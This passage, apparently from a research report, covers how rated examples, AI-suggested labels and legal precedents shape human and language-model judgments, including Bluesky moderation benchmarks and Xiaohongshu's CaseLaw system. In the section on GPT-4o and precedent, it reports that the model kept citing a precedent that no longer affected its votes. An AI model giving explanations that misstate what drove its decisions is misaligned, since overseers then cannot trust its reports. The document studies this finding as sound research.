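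Seeing past ratings may have helped in the 30% of sessions where people had changed their minds most at first. For food, self-disagreement fell by a median of 92% with past ratings and 74% without them. For toxicity, it fell by 81% and 69%. But each of these groups contained only 12 or 15 sessions, and the differences were not significant. The test also took place within one sitting, so it can't show whether past ratings would keep someone's standards consistent over several weeks.

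The full Goldilocks method, in which workers set a lower and an upper limit for each item, takes longer than an ordinary rating. Workers needed a median of 593 seconds for ten comments, including training, compared with 238 seconds for single ratings on a scale with written marks. For food photographs, the times were 430 and 308 seconds. Setting two limits probably accounts for much of the difference, so these figures don't isolate the time added by showing examples.

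The limits add information, because a wide range shows that one person is unsure where an item belongs. Range width was almost uncorrelated with disagreement between people (*R*² below 0.01), so an item can divide a group even when each member finds it easy to place. Asking one labeller the same question repeatedly would miss such disagreements.

### A proposed label for the item itself

Anchoring is much easier to see when a tool suggests an answer. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) studied people who correct the output of a parser, a program that works out the grammatical structure of a sentence. For each word, the annotator records its part of speech, the word it depends on and the relation between the two words. In "you need help", for example, "help" depends on "need" as its object.

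The annotators were five MIT students with two months of training and several months of experience. They annotated 360 sentences written by learners of English. For each sentence, one student wrote an analysis from scratch and another reviewed it. Two more students each reviewed a parser's output, one from Turbo and the other from RBG. The reviewers didn't know whether an analysis came from a person or a program. This produced three sets of reference labels, and the researchers scored both parsers against each set. The table shows how often each parser got both the dependency and the relation right.

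| Reference labels | Turbo accuracy | RBG accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo output, reviewed | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG output, reviewed | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against the human standard, but each scored about four points higher than the other when the reference labels were corrected versions of its own output. Even trained reviewers kept many of the parsers' choices that they or their colleagues would not have made from scratch.

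The human reference labels were also subject to anchoring, since their reviewers saw an existing analysis and left about 95% of it unchanged. The gap between the first row and the others may therefore overstate how much the parsers' scores were inflated. The comparison between the two parsers avoids this problem because both sets of corrected output were produced in the same way.

The fifth student judged the three versions of each sentence without knowing where they came from. When the versions disagreed about which word another depended on, the judge preferred the human version to Turbo's 64% of the time and to RBG's 61% of the time. The preference was strongest, at about 78% to 81% for dependencies and relations, when only one parser had produced the analysis and a reviewer had approved it. When both parsers had produced the same analysis, the judge preferred the human version 58% of the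 time for dependencies and had no clear preference for relations (52%). Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest showing annotators only the output on which several parsers agree, and having them annotate the rest from scratch.

Proposed labels looked more helpful in an older experiment. In 1993, annotators for the Penn Treebank, a large collection of parsed English text, agreed on 92.8% of part-of-speech tags when working from scratch and 96.5% when correcting a program's tags. The Penn Treebank team also judged the corrected tags more accurate. Berzak and colleagues think those annotators had less experience than their own, and their study added a review of the human analyses, which removed some errors. A proposed label can therefore improve the work of people who make many slips, even if it also passes on some of the program's mistakes.

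Agreement can also rise without a shared starting point. Berzak and colleagues had two students analyse each of 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, and two others each review one of the analyses. Agreement on dependencies and relations rose from 88.3% to 90.3%. Each reviewer saw a different analysis, so the gain must have come from correcting errors or from habits the reviewers already shared, not from copying the same proposal.

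Suggestions might matter more where the categories are open to interpretation than in grammar, which has detailed guidelines. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) tested this with 410 crowd workers. In the main experiment, workers labelled 200 excerpts from conversations in New York about health and vaccination, choosing any of 20 labels that applied, such as "mistrust or skepticism". Five people labelled each excerpt in each condition. One group worked without help, while other groups saw GPT-4's labels as plain text, as text that disclosed its AI source, or as highlighted answers in the form.

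Without suggestions, a majority of the five workers chose 40% of GPT-4's labels. With suggestions, a majority chose 81% to 87% of them, depending on how the suggestions were presented. The share chosen by all five workers rose from 8% to between 28% and 38%, and was highest when the answers were highlighted.

This also made GPT-4 look much better at the task. Schroeder and colleagues scored it by F1, which combines the share of the model's labels that match the reference with the share of reference labels that the model finds. GPT-4's labels were the same in both comparisons, but it scored 0.47 against the majority labels of unassisted workers and 0.79 against those of workers who had seen its suggestions as text. Llama 3.1 70B's score rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the reference labels came from workers who had seen Llama's suggestions.

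The suggestions didn't save time. Workers took an average of 54 seconds per excerpt without them and 66 to 79 seconds with GPT-4's, although the assisted groups also had to rate how helpful the suggestions were. Assisted workers felt more confident and said they understood the task better. They failed simple comprehension checks about as often as the other workers, so inattention doesn't seem to explain why they followed the model.

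It is harder to say whether the labels got worse. Majorities of unassisted workers applied "basing decisions on data" to four excerpts, while majorities of those who saw GPT-4's labels as text applied it to 19. GPT-4 may have interpreted the label too broadly, or the unassisted workers may have overlooked relevant passages. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert labels to compare against, and agreement among unassisted workers was low to medium. The experiment does show that the suggestions changed which interpretation prevailed. AI suggestions will have the same influence in any system that lets people review an AI's labels and then uses their answers to check that AI.

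Suggestions don't always change the categories that people choose. In *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo, 2025), 18 people marked events in surveillance-style videos, labelled them as normal or abnormal, and gave them a more specific category. Each person worked on five videos from scratch and five where a program had already proposed each event's start, end and label.

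The proposals cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds and increased agreement between annotators. But the entropy of the labels, the same measure of spread that He and colleagues used for principles, changed only slightly. Annotators seem to have used the proposals mainly to decide where events began and ended, which is partly arbitrary, and to have kept much of their disagreement about what the events were. With only about three annotations per video in each condition, the study could easily have missed a modest shift in the labels toward the proposals, and Gutiérrez and colleagues do not rule this out.

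### How firm the distinction is

Rated examples and proposed labels seem to affect people differently, but none of these experiments compared them directly, and their tasks and measures differed. The Goldilocks workers placed items on a slider, Berzak's students analysed grammar and Schroeder's workers chose among 20 themes. Berzak and Schroeder measured how far people moved towards a particular tool's answers, whereas Goldilocks measured only how far people differed from each other. To measure how its examples influenced ratings, Goldilocks would have had to put one in the wrong place on the slider and check whether ratings of similar items shifted towards it.

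Case Law Grounding offers some indirect support for the distinction, because its participants often reached verdicts that differed from the labels of the precedents they had just chosen. But they saw up to 15 cases, often with conflicting labels, so they had more room for independent judgment than someone shown a single suggestion.

The distinction also weakens as the retrieved case becomes more similar to the new one. Goldilocks spreads its main examples across the whole scale to show what low, middling and high ratings look like. But if a retrieval system finds a comment that differs from the new one by only a word or two, its label is in effect a proposed label for the new comment. The annotator may accept it as readily as Schroeder's workers accepted GPT-4's suggestions, even if the difference should change the label.

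## Judges, students and language models given opposite precedents

In most of the experiments so far, a precedent was only an earlier item and the label or rating that someone gave it. A court's precedent also states a rule and the reasons for it, so a later judge can follow the rule without copying the result. The legal scholars Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn tested how much such a precedent matters by having people decide the same appeal after receiving one of two real precedents that supported opposite outcomes. US federal judges did not detectably follow the precedent they received, but law students did, as did most of the language models that other researchers later gave the same test.

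### One appeal and two precedents

Spamann and Klöhn (2016), in *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought*, based the case in their experiment on the prosecution of Momčilo Perišić, who held the highest post in the Yugoslav army. His army supported Bosnian Serb forces that attacked Muslim civilians, and prosecutors at the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia charged him with aiding and abetting their crimes. The appeal depended on whether knowingly giving substantial help to people committing crimes is enough to convict a defendant, or whether the defendant must have "specifically directed" the help towards the crimes.

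Participants played an appeals judge who had to affirm or reverse the conviction. Each received the agreed facts, both sides' briefs, the tribunal's statute, the trial judgment and one earlier appeal decision. Some received *Šainović* (2014), which held that the prosecution need not prove specific direction, so it supports the conviction. The others received *Vasiljević* (2004), which held that the prosecution must prove it, so it supports reversal.

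The tribunal itself had changed its reading of the same article of its statute. It overturned Perišić's conviction in 2013 for lack of specific direction, then dropped the requirement in *Šainović* a year later. The judges rejected the requirement again in 2015, but only by three votes to two, according to *The Arbitrariness of ICTY Jurisprudence (Specific-Direction Style)* (2015), a post on the international-law blog Opinio Juris. Because experts are this divided, the appeal has no reference label, so the experiment can measure a precedent's influence on decisions but not whether it made them more accurate.

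Spamann and Klöhn also varied the fictitious defendant. Some participants judged Ante Horvat, a Croat who regretted the violence and later helped lead a reconciliation commission. Others judged Borislav Vuković, a Serb who ridiculed the tribunal and showed no remorse. These details should not affect the legal question, so the effect of the precedent can be compared with theirs.

The precedents were persuasive, not binding, so participants could depart from them, and a vote against the precedent is not necessarily a mistake. The experiment also cannot show how labellers would behave if a system instructed them to follow every case that applies.

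### How the judges and students voted

The first participants were 31 US federal judges. Spamann and Klöhn later compared them with 91 students from elite US law schools in *Can Law Students Replace Judges in Experiments of Judicial Decision-Making* (2024). In *Judge AI* (2026), Posner and Saran then gave the case to a May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o 25 times in each of the four conditions. The table shows how often each group voted to affirm the conviction, derived from the differences between groups that Posner and Saran published.

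| Precedent supports | Defendant | Judges | Students | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conviction | Sympathetic | 40% (4 of 10) | 91% | 100% |
| Conviction | Unsympathetic | 100% (7 of 7) | 92% | 96% |
| Reversal | Sympathetic | 83% (5 of 6) | 60% | 80% |
| Reversal | Unsympathetic | 88% (7 of 8) | 61% | 72% |

Among the judges, 11 of the 17 with the precedent for conviction affirmed, compared with 12 of the 14 with the precedent for reversal. This is the opposite of what following the precedent would produce, although the difference was not statistically significant. The defendant mattered more. Judges affirmed 14 of 15 times against Vuković and nine of 16 times against Horvat, a gap of 37 percentage points. (The 2016 abstract gives 45. Posner and Saran used a version of the data in which Spamann and Klöhn had corrected the votes of three judges whose written reasons contradicted them.)

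With so few judges, a few votes can shape the overall pattern. Only eight judges voted to reverse, and six of them were among the ten given the sympathetic defendant and the precedent for conviction. The sample is still informative about large effects. In Posner and Saran's regression, the 95% confidence interval for the judges runs from 11 points in the precedent's direction to 42 points against it. The students' votes moved 32 points in the precedent's direction, well outside that range.

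A larger experiment also found no precedent effect, which makes the earlier result less likely to be due to chance in a small sample. In *Judges in the Lab*, Spamann and colleagues (2021) gave an international criminal appeal to 299 judges from seven countries and randomly assigned a precedent that disfavoured, favoured or strongly favoured the defendant. *Experimental Investigations of Judicial Decision-Making* (Holste and Spamann, 2023) reviews the few experiments that directly test the effect of law and calls that effect "puzzlingly weak". Spamann took part in much of this work, though, so it would be useful to see results from another team using a different kind of case.

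The precedents could change votes, as the students' decisions show. Students affirmed 92% of the time with the precedent for conviction and 60% with the precedent for reversal, and the defendant's character made almost no difference. Law professors whom Spamann and Klöhn surveyed had predicted that the precedent would matter more than the defendant to judges too.

The judges' written reasons would have misled anyone trying to learn what had influenced them. The judges mentioned the precedent in 61% of their explanations, about as often as the students (63%), and never mentioned the defendant's character. A developer who reads labellers' explanations to check whether they use precedents could be misled in the same way. Giving labellers opposite precedents and counting their votes is a much better test.

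### What moved GPT-4o

GPT-4o affirmed in 98% of runs with the precedent for conviction and in 76% of runs with the precedent for reversal. This 22-point difference was significant (*p* < 0.01), while the six-point difference between defendants was not. The model therefore behaved more like the students than like the judges, although the precedent affected it less than it affected the students.

The model also tended to affirm the conviction, whichever precedent it was given. Posner and Saran suggest that it may have learned from its training data that appeals courts usually affirm, or that it may have given more weight to the defendant's conduct than to the precedent. The precedent had a larger effect when they asked the model to act as a legal scholar and say whether the trial court was correct. An effect of sympathy also appeared, but the model approved of the sympathetic defendant's conviction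 more often, whereas the judges had favoured that defendant.

Because of this lean, two runs under the same conditions would agree about 96% of the time with the precedent for conviction, but only about 64% of the time with the precedent for reversal. A precedent that goes against a labeller's usual reading can make labels inconsistent on an item that would otherwise be easy. The experiment had no condition without a precedent, so it can't show whether having one reduced disagreement overall.

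The individual decisions were also hard to reproduce. Posner and Saran later repeated all 100 runs with the same seeds, and 24 outcomes changed. Seeds are numbers meant to fix the model's random choices, but at the rates in the table, about 20 outcomes would have changed in new runs without fixed seeds. The effect of the precedent persisted in the repeat, so the average was much more stable than the individual decisions.

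GPT-4o's explanations were no more reliable than the judges'. In the main test, it cited the precedent in 99% of them. In another test, Posner and Saran told the model that real judges often consider how sympathetic a defendant is and that it should do so too. The precedent then no longer had an effect, but the model cited it 89% of the time.

Posner and Saran acknowledge a limit to treating repeated runs as a sample. The 31 judges had different careers and views, while the 100 runs all came from one model reading one case. The *p*-value therefore shows only that the precedent's effect was larger than that model's random variation. More runs would not show whether the effect holds for other models or other cases.

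Posner and Saran's tests on six other models, from OpenAI, Google and Meta, are more useful. They ran each model at two temperature settings (temperature controls how random a model's output is) and found an effect in the precedent's direction in 11 of the 12 tests. The exception was OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which moved against the precedent at a temperature of 0.7 and with it at 1.0. There is no legal reason for that reversal, so the model's response to precedent was probably unstable.

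GPT-4o decided from summaries it wrote of the trial judgment and the precedents, because the judgment ran to about 164,000 words and the precedents averaged 37,000, too much for it to take in at once. A summary could make the rule in a precedent much easier to spot than it was for judges who had less than an hour with the full text. But in the additional tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Scout all followed the precedent when they received the complete documents, so a model doesn't need a summary to be influenced.

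The effect of sympathy is less settled. None of the tests with summaries found an effect, but four of the eight with full documents did, and in one of those four the model favoured the unsympathetic defendant. Posner and Saran suspect that the summaries left out the subtle details about the defendants, but this is doubtful because those details appeared only in the agreed facts and the briefs, which GPT-4o received word for word.

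### Following a rule and following a label

A holding is the rule a court lays down to decide a case. The holding in *Šainović* covers any defendant who helps others commit crimes, and the court explained in its judgment why it adopted that rule. A later reader can check whether the rule fits the new facts and whether the reasons are sound. If the case store recorded only "conviction affirmed", the reader would have to guess which facts mattered.

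One federal judge followed *Šainović*'s statement about specific direction even after considering that it might be only a side remark, which later courts may disregard. The judge did so because the statement was "heavily researched, well-reasoned, and deeply analyzed". That reason concerns the quality of the argument, which the judge could not have assessed from a bare label.

A change in votes is therefore harder to interpret here than in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), which switches only the labels. Someone who changes their vote after reading a good argument about the statute has done more than copy an answer. They may have adopted a reading that they would also apply to cases with quite different facts, which is what advocates of precedent hope for.

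The experiment doesn't establish this. A student could have noticed which side the precedent favoured and voted that way without considering the reasons. The two judgments also differ in age, facts and depth of argument, so the researchers varied more than the rule. To isolate the effect of the reasons, they would have needed another group that saw the same holding without the explanation.

The votes may also understate how many people accepted the rule. A participant could agree with *Vasiljević* that help must be specifically directed at the crimes, decide that this defendant's help met that standard, and affirm the conviction. In the table, that person looks the same as someone who ignored the precedent.

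Even a precedent that gives reasons can misread the text. *Šainović* and *Vasiljević* cannot both be the right reading of the statute, yet each shifted the votes of the students and GPT-4o in its own direction, so at least one shifted them towards a wrong reading. In an AI feedback system, a mistaken holding could do more damage than a mistaken label, because labellers could apply it to items that look nothing like the original case.

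### A car accident under two doctrines

War-crimes appeals are unusual, but researchers have repeated the comparison on more ordinary material. Klerman and Spamann (2022), in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, gave 61 federal judges 50 minutes to decide which state's law should govern the damages from a car accident. Posner and Saran (2026), in *Silicon Formalism*, gave the same materials to GPT-5, this time in full.

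In the case, a passenger sued the friend who had been driving. A court had valued the passenger's pain, disfigurement and similar losses at $750,000. Kansas law capped such damages at $250,000, while Nebraska law had no cap. The accident happened in one state and both people lived in the other. Half the conditions placed the lawsuit in Wyoming, where courts apply the law of the state where the accident happened. The rest placed it in South Dakota, where courts apply the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the case. Klerman and Spamann took this to mean the state where both people lived, relying partly on two earlier South Dakota decisions.

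By the researchers' standard, the judges answered correctly 52% of the time, and GPT-5 answered correctly in all 200 runs (25 in each of eight conditions). Neither significantly favoured the more sympathetic party.

One of the South Dakota decisions, *Selle v. Pierce*, helps show whether a labeller is applying a precedent's rule or copying its result. The court applied Nebraska law because both parties lived in Nebraska, so a labeller who copied the result would choose Nebraska in every South Dakota case. GPT-5 chose Kansas in all 50 South Dakota runs where the two people lived in Kansas, so it was applying the rule. It may not have learned the rule from *Selle*, since the briefs spelled it out and the model may have known it already. The researchers also switched the whole governing doctrine, not a single precedent, so the experiment doesn't measure how much *Selle* contributed.

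Gemini 3 Pro matched GPT-5's perfect score and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 92%, but GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout were right only half the time. GPT-4.1 followed the South Dakota doctrine in every run and the Wyoming rule in none. It applied the law of the state where both people lived, whatever the governing doctrine was. Two copies of GPT-4.1 would therefore have agreed with each other on every case, even though both got every Wyoming case wrong.

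All these scores depend on the researchers' view of the correct answer, which is open to question in the South Dakota cases. Posner and Saran think South Dakota's looser standard allows a judge to weigh other connections and choose the state where the accident happened. This particularly affects the comparison with the judges, because 48 of the 61 had a South Dakota case and only 22 of those gave the expected answer. Of the 13 judges who had a case under Wyoming's clearer rule, 10 gave the expected answer.

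Legitimate discretion explains only part of the gap. Of the 26 South Dakota judges who departed from the expected answer, 14 relied on where the two people lived at the time of the lawsuit, although the doctrine depends on where they lived at the time of the accident. By contrast, the two Wyoming judges who avoided the Kansas cap both knew what the rule required but invoked a public policy exception.

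## Written policy against past decisions on Bluesky posts

Case Law Grounding found large gains from past cases, but it scored labels by how well they matched a group's own decisions. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (Majumdar, Paul and colleagues, 2026) also compared written rules with past decisions, giving AI models either the written policy of Bluesky, a social network, or a set of its past moderation decisions. Its reference labels came from people who had applied the policy's definitions. The best model did about equally well with either the policy or the past decisions. But when the researchers picked the past decisions most similar to the new post, as most precedent systems do, the models wrongly flagged many more harmless posts.

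### The posts and the reference labels

Bluesky publishes its users' posts and the labels its moderation service attaches to them. Most of these labels hide a post or put a warning on it, and users can change those settings. The study used nine of them, including "porn", "graphic-media", "rude", "intolerant" and "threat". According to Bluesky's transparency report (2026), automated systems applied 95% of its labels in 2025, but people applied every "rude", "intolerant" and "threat" label.

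The researchers collected about 4,000 posts from 2025 in a dataset called *ModerationBench*. It has four parts of roughly equal size.

| Part | Source of the posts | Unsafe according to annotators | Labelled by Bluesky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | All public posts | 2.7% | 0.6% |
| Moderated | Posts with a Bluesky label, balanced across the nine labels | 83.7% | 100% |
| Near-moderated | Unlabelled posts most similar to the moderated ones | 34.6% | 0% |
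| Safe | Verified organisations, such as news outlets and universities | 0% | 0% |

Two of the researchers labelled every post using Bluesky's definitions, and a third settled their disagreements. The two had first labelled 100 posts as a pilot and agreed on rules for borderline cases such as artistic nudity and political criticism. Their kappa was 0.813. Accuracy against these labels is a closer measure of faithfulness than accuracy in Case Law Grounding was, because a model doesn't score higher for repeating a platform decision that the annotators thought the definitions didn't support. But the annotators were not professional moderators, and they saw each post without the conversation around it.

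### What the models received

All the models could read images as well as text. In the policy condition, the fullest prompt contained about 3,000 words: a short definition of each label, Bluesky's Community Guidelines, and detailed rules on what each label covers. Bluesky doesn't publish the rules its human moderators use, so the researchers wrote the detailed rules with help from a Claude model, using Bluesky's transparency report and the documentation of its image-scanning supplier.

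Some of these rules resemble the annotators' approach, such as treating swearing as harmless when it isn't aimed at anyone. This may have given the policy condition an advantage, since the models given examples didn't see the detailed rules.

In the example condition, the models received the short definitions, ten past posts for each of the nine labels, and ten safe posts. Majumdar and colleagues chose the examples in three ways:

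- **Random** examples came from anywhere among the posts with a given label.
- **Prototypical** examples were the posts closest to the average embedding of all posts with that label, so they show what a typical "rude" or "porn" post looks like.
- **Contextual** examples were the posts with that label that were most similar to the new post, so they changed every time.

The study compares definitions plus rules with definitions plus cases. No model received the full policy and the examples together, because the prompts were already very long. Many of the past decisions also predate the policy text, since the new guidelines took effect on 15 October 2025, according to Bluesky's *Building Healthier Social Media* (2025).

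### Similar scores from different mistakes

The main measure was again F1, calculated here from precision (the share of flagged posts that are unsafe) and recall (the share of unsafe posts that the model flags):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. It suits random posts because a model that flagged nothing would label 97% of them correctly but have a recall of zero.

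Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash had the best F1 on random posts in both conditions, scoring 0.60 with the full policy and 0.59 with prototypical examples. Bluesky's own service scored 0.22. The annotators found 27 unsafe posts among the 1,000, but the published scores imply that the models were tested on only 24 of them, probably because the researchers left out posts with video. The table shows the counts that fit the published precision and recall.

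| Model | Guidance | Unsafe posts found, out of 24 | Safe posts flagged | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Policy | 16 | 13 | 0.60 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Prototypical examples | 16 | 14 | 0.59 |
| Gemma 4 | Policy | 16 | 22 | 0.52 |
| Gemma 4 | Prototypical examples | 22 | 48 | 0.47 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Policy | 14 | 31 | 0.41 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | Prototypical examples | 21 | 56 | 0.42 |

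Gemini's two scores differ by a single harmless post. The annotators initially disagreed about 31 of the random posts, so this gap is too small to show which approach is better.

The other two models, Google's open-weight Gemma 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, behaved quite differently in the two conditions. GPT-5.6 found seven more unsafe posts with examples than with the policy, but it also wrongly flagged 25 more safe ones, so its F1 barely changed. A platform that wanted to catch more violations might prefer the examples, while one that worried about over-flagging would prefer the policy.

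The near-moderated posts are better evidence that the approaches perform similarly, because about 340 of them were unsafe. Gemini scored 0.83 with the policy and 0.84 with prototypical examples, Gemma 0.81 and 0.82, and GPT-5.6 0.79 and 0.76. The moderated posts are much weaker evidence because so many of them are unsafe that flagging every post would score 0.91, and these three models scored 0.91 to 0.93.

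Most of the weaker open-weight models did better with the policy. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 flagged about 3% of random posts with the full policy and 22% with prototypical examples. The way the researchers ran these models may be part of the reason. The full set of examples didn't fit into one prompt, so they split the labels into three groups, asked about each group separately and flagged a post if any answer was "unsafe". If each answer wrongly flags 5% of safe posts, and the errors are independent, the combined system wrongly flags 1 − 0.95³, or about 14%, of them.

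### The cost of showing examples

Examples were much more expensive than the policy. The table shows what it cost to label the whole benchmark with the two commercial models.

| Guidance | Gemini 3.5 Flash | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Full policy | $41 | $63 |
| Random examples | $158 | $819 |
| Prototypical examples | $113 | $2,001 |
| Contextual examples | $494 | $2,553 |

Gemma 4, which the researchers ran on their own hardware, was about 6.5 times slower with prototypical examples than with the policy. On random posts, it averaged 14.7 seconds with contextual examples and just under one second with the policy.

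Much of this cost comes from the many images in the examples. Contextual examples cost the most because they change with every post, whereas a system can process fixed examples once and reuse the result. Showing five short text precedents would cost far less than showing 100 posts with pictures, so these figures are a poor guide to the cost of precedents in general.

### Why the most similar examples did worse

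Most models had their best F1 on random posts with prototypical examples and did much worse with contextual ones. Across the ten models tested with examples, the share of safe posts wrongly flagged was 13.6% with prototypical examples, 17.2% with random ones and 28.7% with contextual ones. Meta's Llama 4 Scout flagged 49% of random posts with contextual examples. Gemini was the exception, flagging less than 6% under all three methods.

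Many of the errors involved the label "rude", which the ten models wrongly applied to posts 523 times with prototypical examples and 1,247 times with contextual ones. Majumdar and colleagues suspect that several models were matching superficial features of the wording or images.

The mix of labels may matter as much as similarity. Each full set of examples contained 90 violations and ten safe posts, whereas about 97% of random posts are safe. Models' answers often shift toward the proportion of labels in their examples. *BiasICL* (Xu, Janizek and colleagues, 2025) tested three commercial models on medical images and found that they gave more positive answers as the share of positive labels among their examples rose.

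A lopsided mix doesn't always have this effect, though. In *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt*, Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi (2026) gave a small Llama model four examples before it accepted or rejected answers to questions about videos. When three of the examples were acceptances, it accepted 86% of the answers in one dataset, while human annotators accepted 57%. When three were rejections, it accepted 58%. Ahmad and colleagues think the model already leaned towards acceptance, so only the first mix pushed it further in that direction. They tested only one set of examples for each lopsided mix, and the two sets covered different types of question. But the same explanation could apply to Bluesky posts, because models that saw only the short label definitions already flagged too many of them.

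The label mix can't be the whole explanation, because it was the same for all three ways of choosing examples. It probably did more harm when the examples resembled the new post. Suppose someone writes "this bloody train is late again". The contextual method finds the ten most similar posts that Bluesky labelled "rude", and some of them may well be complaints in the same tone. It also finds the ten most similar safe posts, but all the safe examples came from verified organisations, so the closest might be a news report about rail delays. The prompt would then imply that posts in this tone break the rules.

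Xu and colleagues found that models can learn this kind of local pattern. When the examples showed more malignant skin lesions in patients of one skin tone, the models predicted malignancy more often for new patients with that skin tone. The models in the Bluesky study may likewise have learned that casual or angry posts are usually violations.

Similar examples also do more harm when their labels are wrong. *Z-ICL* (2022) describes a "copying effect", in which a language model tends to repeat the label of an example that closely resembles the new item, whether or not the label is correct. *Contrast Matters* (2026) found that models fine-tuned with only similar examples copied blindly more than models whose examples also provided contrast.

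Many of Bluesky's "rude" labels would make poor precedents. In a companion study, *Characterizing Bluesky Content Moderation Service* (Singh, Jarollahi and colleagues, 2026), annotators judged only 51% of sampled "rude" posts to be unsafe, compared with 67% of "intolerant" posts and all of the "porn" posts. The moderators may still have been right, because 97% of the "rude" posts were replies and the annotators couldn't see what they were replying to. "Sure you did" might be friendly in one conversation and cruel in another. The models didn't see the conversations either, so even a correct label could mislead them.

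Majumdar and colleagues didn't vary the number of safe examples, so their experiment can't separate the effect of similarity from the effect of the label mix. Their setup also differs from ordinary retrieval, which takes the few closest cases regardless of label. With a case store full of everyday posts, most of the cases retrieved for a harmless post would probably be harmless too.

### Violations that Bluesky missed

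Building such a case store from Bluesky's records would be difficult because the platform doesn't mark posts as safe and, as on Reddit, a missing label may only mean that no moderator saw the post. Singh and colleagues found that Bluesky had labelled only six of the 27 unsafe posts in the random sample. All six labels were of the automated kinds, and the platform had labelled none of the posts that would have needed a label applied by hand.

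For each moderated post, the researchers searched 40 million others for the most similar one that Bluesky had not labelled. Annotators judged 34.6% of these near-moderated posts unsafe. If developers treated unlabelled posts as safe precedents, about 2% of a random selection would be missed violations. But retrieval favours posts similar to the new one, so when the new post was a likely violation, perhaps a third of the unlabelled posts retrieved would be wrongly treated as safe.

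The organisational posts avoid this problem because the annotators found no violations in a sample of 1,000, but these posts don't represent what ordinary users write. To build a better case store, people would need to review ordinary posts and record which ones are acceptable, especially those that resemble violations.

### Whether examples made the models agree

The published agreement figures for the two approaches aren't directly comparable, because the main examples involve different pairs of models. With the full policy, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 had a Gwet's AC1 of 0.78 on the moderated posts. With prototypical examples, Gemma 4 and Gemini 3.5 reached 0.82.

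Some indirect evidence suggests that examples didn't reduce agreement. Majumdar and colleagues report that Gemma and Qwen agreed more than any other pair when models had written instructions. If that also holds for the moderated posts with the full policy, Gemma and Gemini scored no more than 0.78 there and agreed slightly more with examples. But the difference is small, and copying could explain it, since the models saw decisions from the same source.

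A better comparison is between Gemma's own labels in the two conditions, which matched for 82.4% of the moderated posts. The researchers examined 27 posts that Gemma called safe with the policy but unsafe with prototypical examples, and annotators agreed with the policy-based label on 22 of them.

Bluesky had labelled all 27 of these posts, so the examples moved Gemma towards the platform's decisions and, in most cases, away from what the annotators thought the written policy required. One post, "Performative horseshit", is crude, but the annotators judged it safe. We would expect this shift if Gemma had learned the platform's habits from the examples, although the surplus of violations could also have caused it. The researchers didn't examine posts that changed from unsafe to safe, and those might have favoured the examples.

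### Whether the models relied on the same rules

Two models can agree on a label for different reasons. To check for this, Majumdar and colleagues asked models that had the full policy to explain each decision on the moderated posts and quote the passages that supported it. They then counted how often each model cited each of the policy's 177 rules.

They compared these counts using Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when two models rank the rules in the same order, from most to least cited, and about 0 when the rankings are unrelated. For Gemma and Qwen, the correlation was 0.82 on posts they labeled the same way and 0.58 on posts they labeled differently. For Gemma and Gemini, it fell from 0.87 to 0.48.

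Some disagreements seem to come from different readings of the policy. One post read "Punching nazis should be as American as baseball and apple pie". Gemma called it a threat, citing the rule against promoting violence, while Qwen called it safe, citing the policy's protection for provocative political opinions. A developer could then clarify which rule takes priority.

The drop in correlation is weaker evidence, because it would happen even if the models chose their quotations after choosing a label. If one model labels a picture "porn" and another labels it "sexual", each will usually quote the definition of its own label. The correlations also compare total counts, so two models could cite the same rules equally often but on different posts. Neither Gemma nor Qwen ever cited about 40% of the rules, which raises the correlation because those rules rank last for both models.

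Quotations measure faithfulness better when someone checks whether they support the decision, but this check is also difficult. When Gemma and Qwen disagreed, two of the researchers judged which model had better support from the policy, and their kappa was only 0.25. Even a good quotation doesn't prove that the rule influenced the model. In the war-crimes experiment, GPT-4o kept citing a precedent that no longer affected its votes. The researchers report citations only for models that had the written policy, so we don't know whether past decisions change which rules a model cites.

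## Moderation by vote of past cases when the policy changes

In the Bluesky study, models read each post and chose a label. *Case as Judge* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes CaseLaw, a moderation system from the Chinese social platform Xiaohongshu (also known as RedNote), which instead retrieves similar past posts and decides by a vote of their labels. No model consults the policy when the system decides. In the company's own test, CaseLaw stayed almost as accurate after a policy change as before it, but only because people had relabelled the past cases.

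### From a post to a vote

A post may contain text, pictures, video and sound. NoteCap, a model that Lu and colleagues trained on 100,000 annotated posts, turns it into a structured summary. The summary quotes about six to eight suspicious passages and gives the main claim, topic, subtopic and style of expression. The system then embeds the summary and retrieves the nearest cases from its store (16 out of 40,000 in the main test).

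Each stored case has its own similarity threshold *τ*ᵢ, and a retrieved case votes only if its similarity to the new post, *s*ᵢ, is at least *τ*ᵢ. The developers set each threshold by checking, on separate posts, how many violations it would catch and how many safe posts it would wrongly flag. Cases that only hint at a risk get higher thresholds. The label with the most votes wins, and ties go to the label whose supporting cases have the highest average similarity to the post. If no case qualifies, the post goes to a human moderator.

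Suppose someone writes that an ex-boyfriend lied about money, and the system retrieves these five invented cases.

| Past case | Similarity | Threshold | Label | Votes? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rant about an ex and "men like him" | 0.91 | 0.85 | Mid-risk | Yes |
| Claim that all men lie about money | 0.88 | 0.90 | High-risk | No |
| Advice for couples on discussing money | 0.86 | 0.80 | Safe | Yes |
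| Account of one husband's gambling | 0.84 | 0.80 | Mid-risk | Yes |
| Sadness after a break-up | 0.82 | 0.78 | Safe | Yes |

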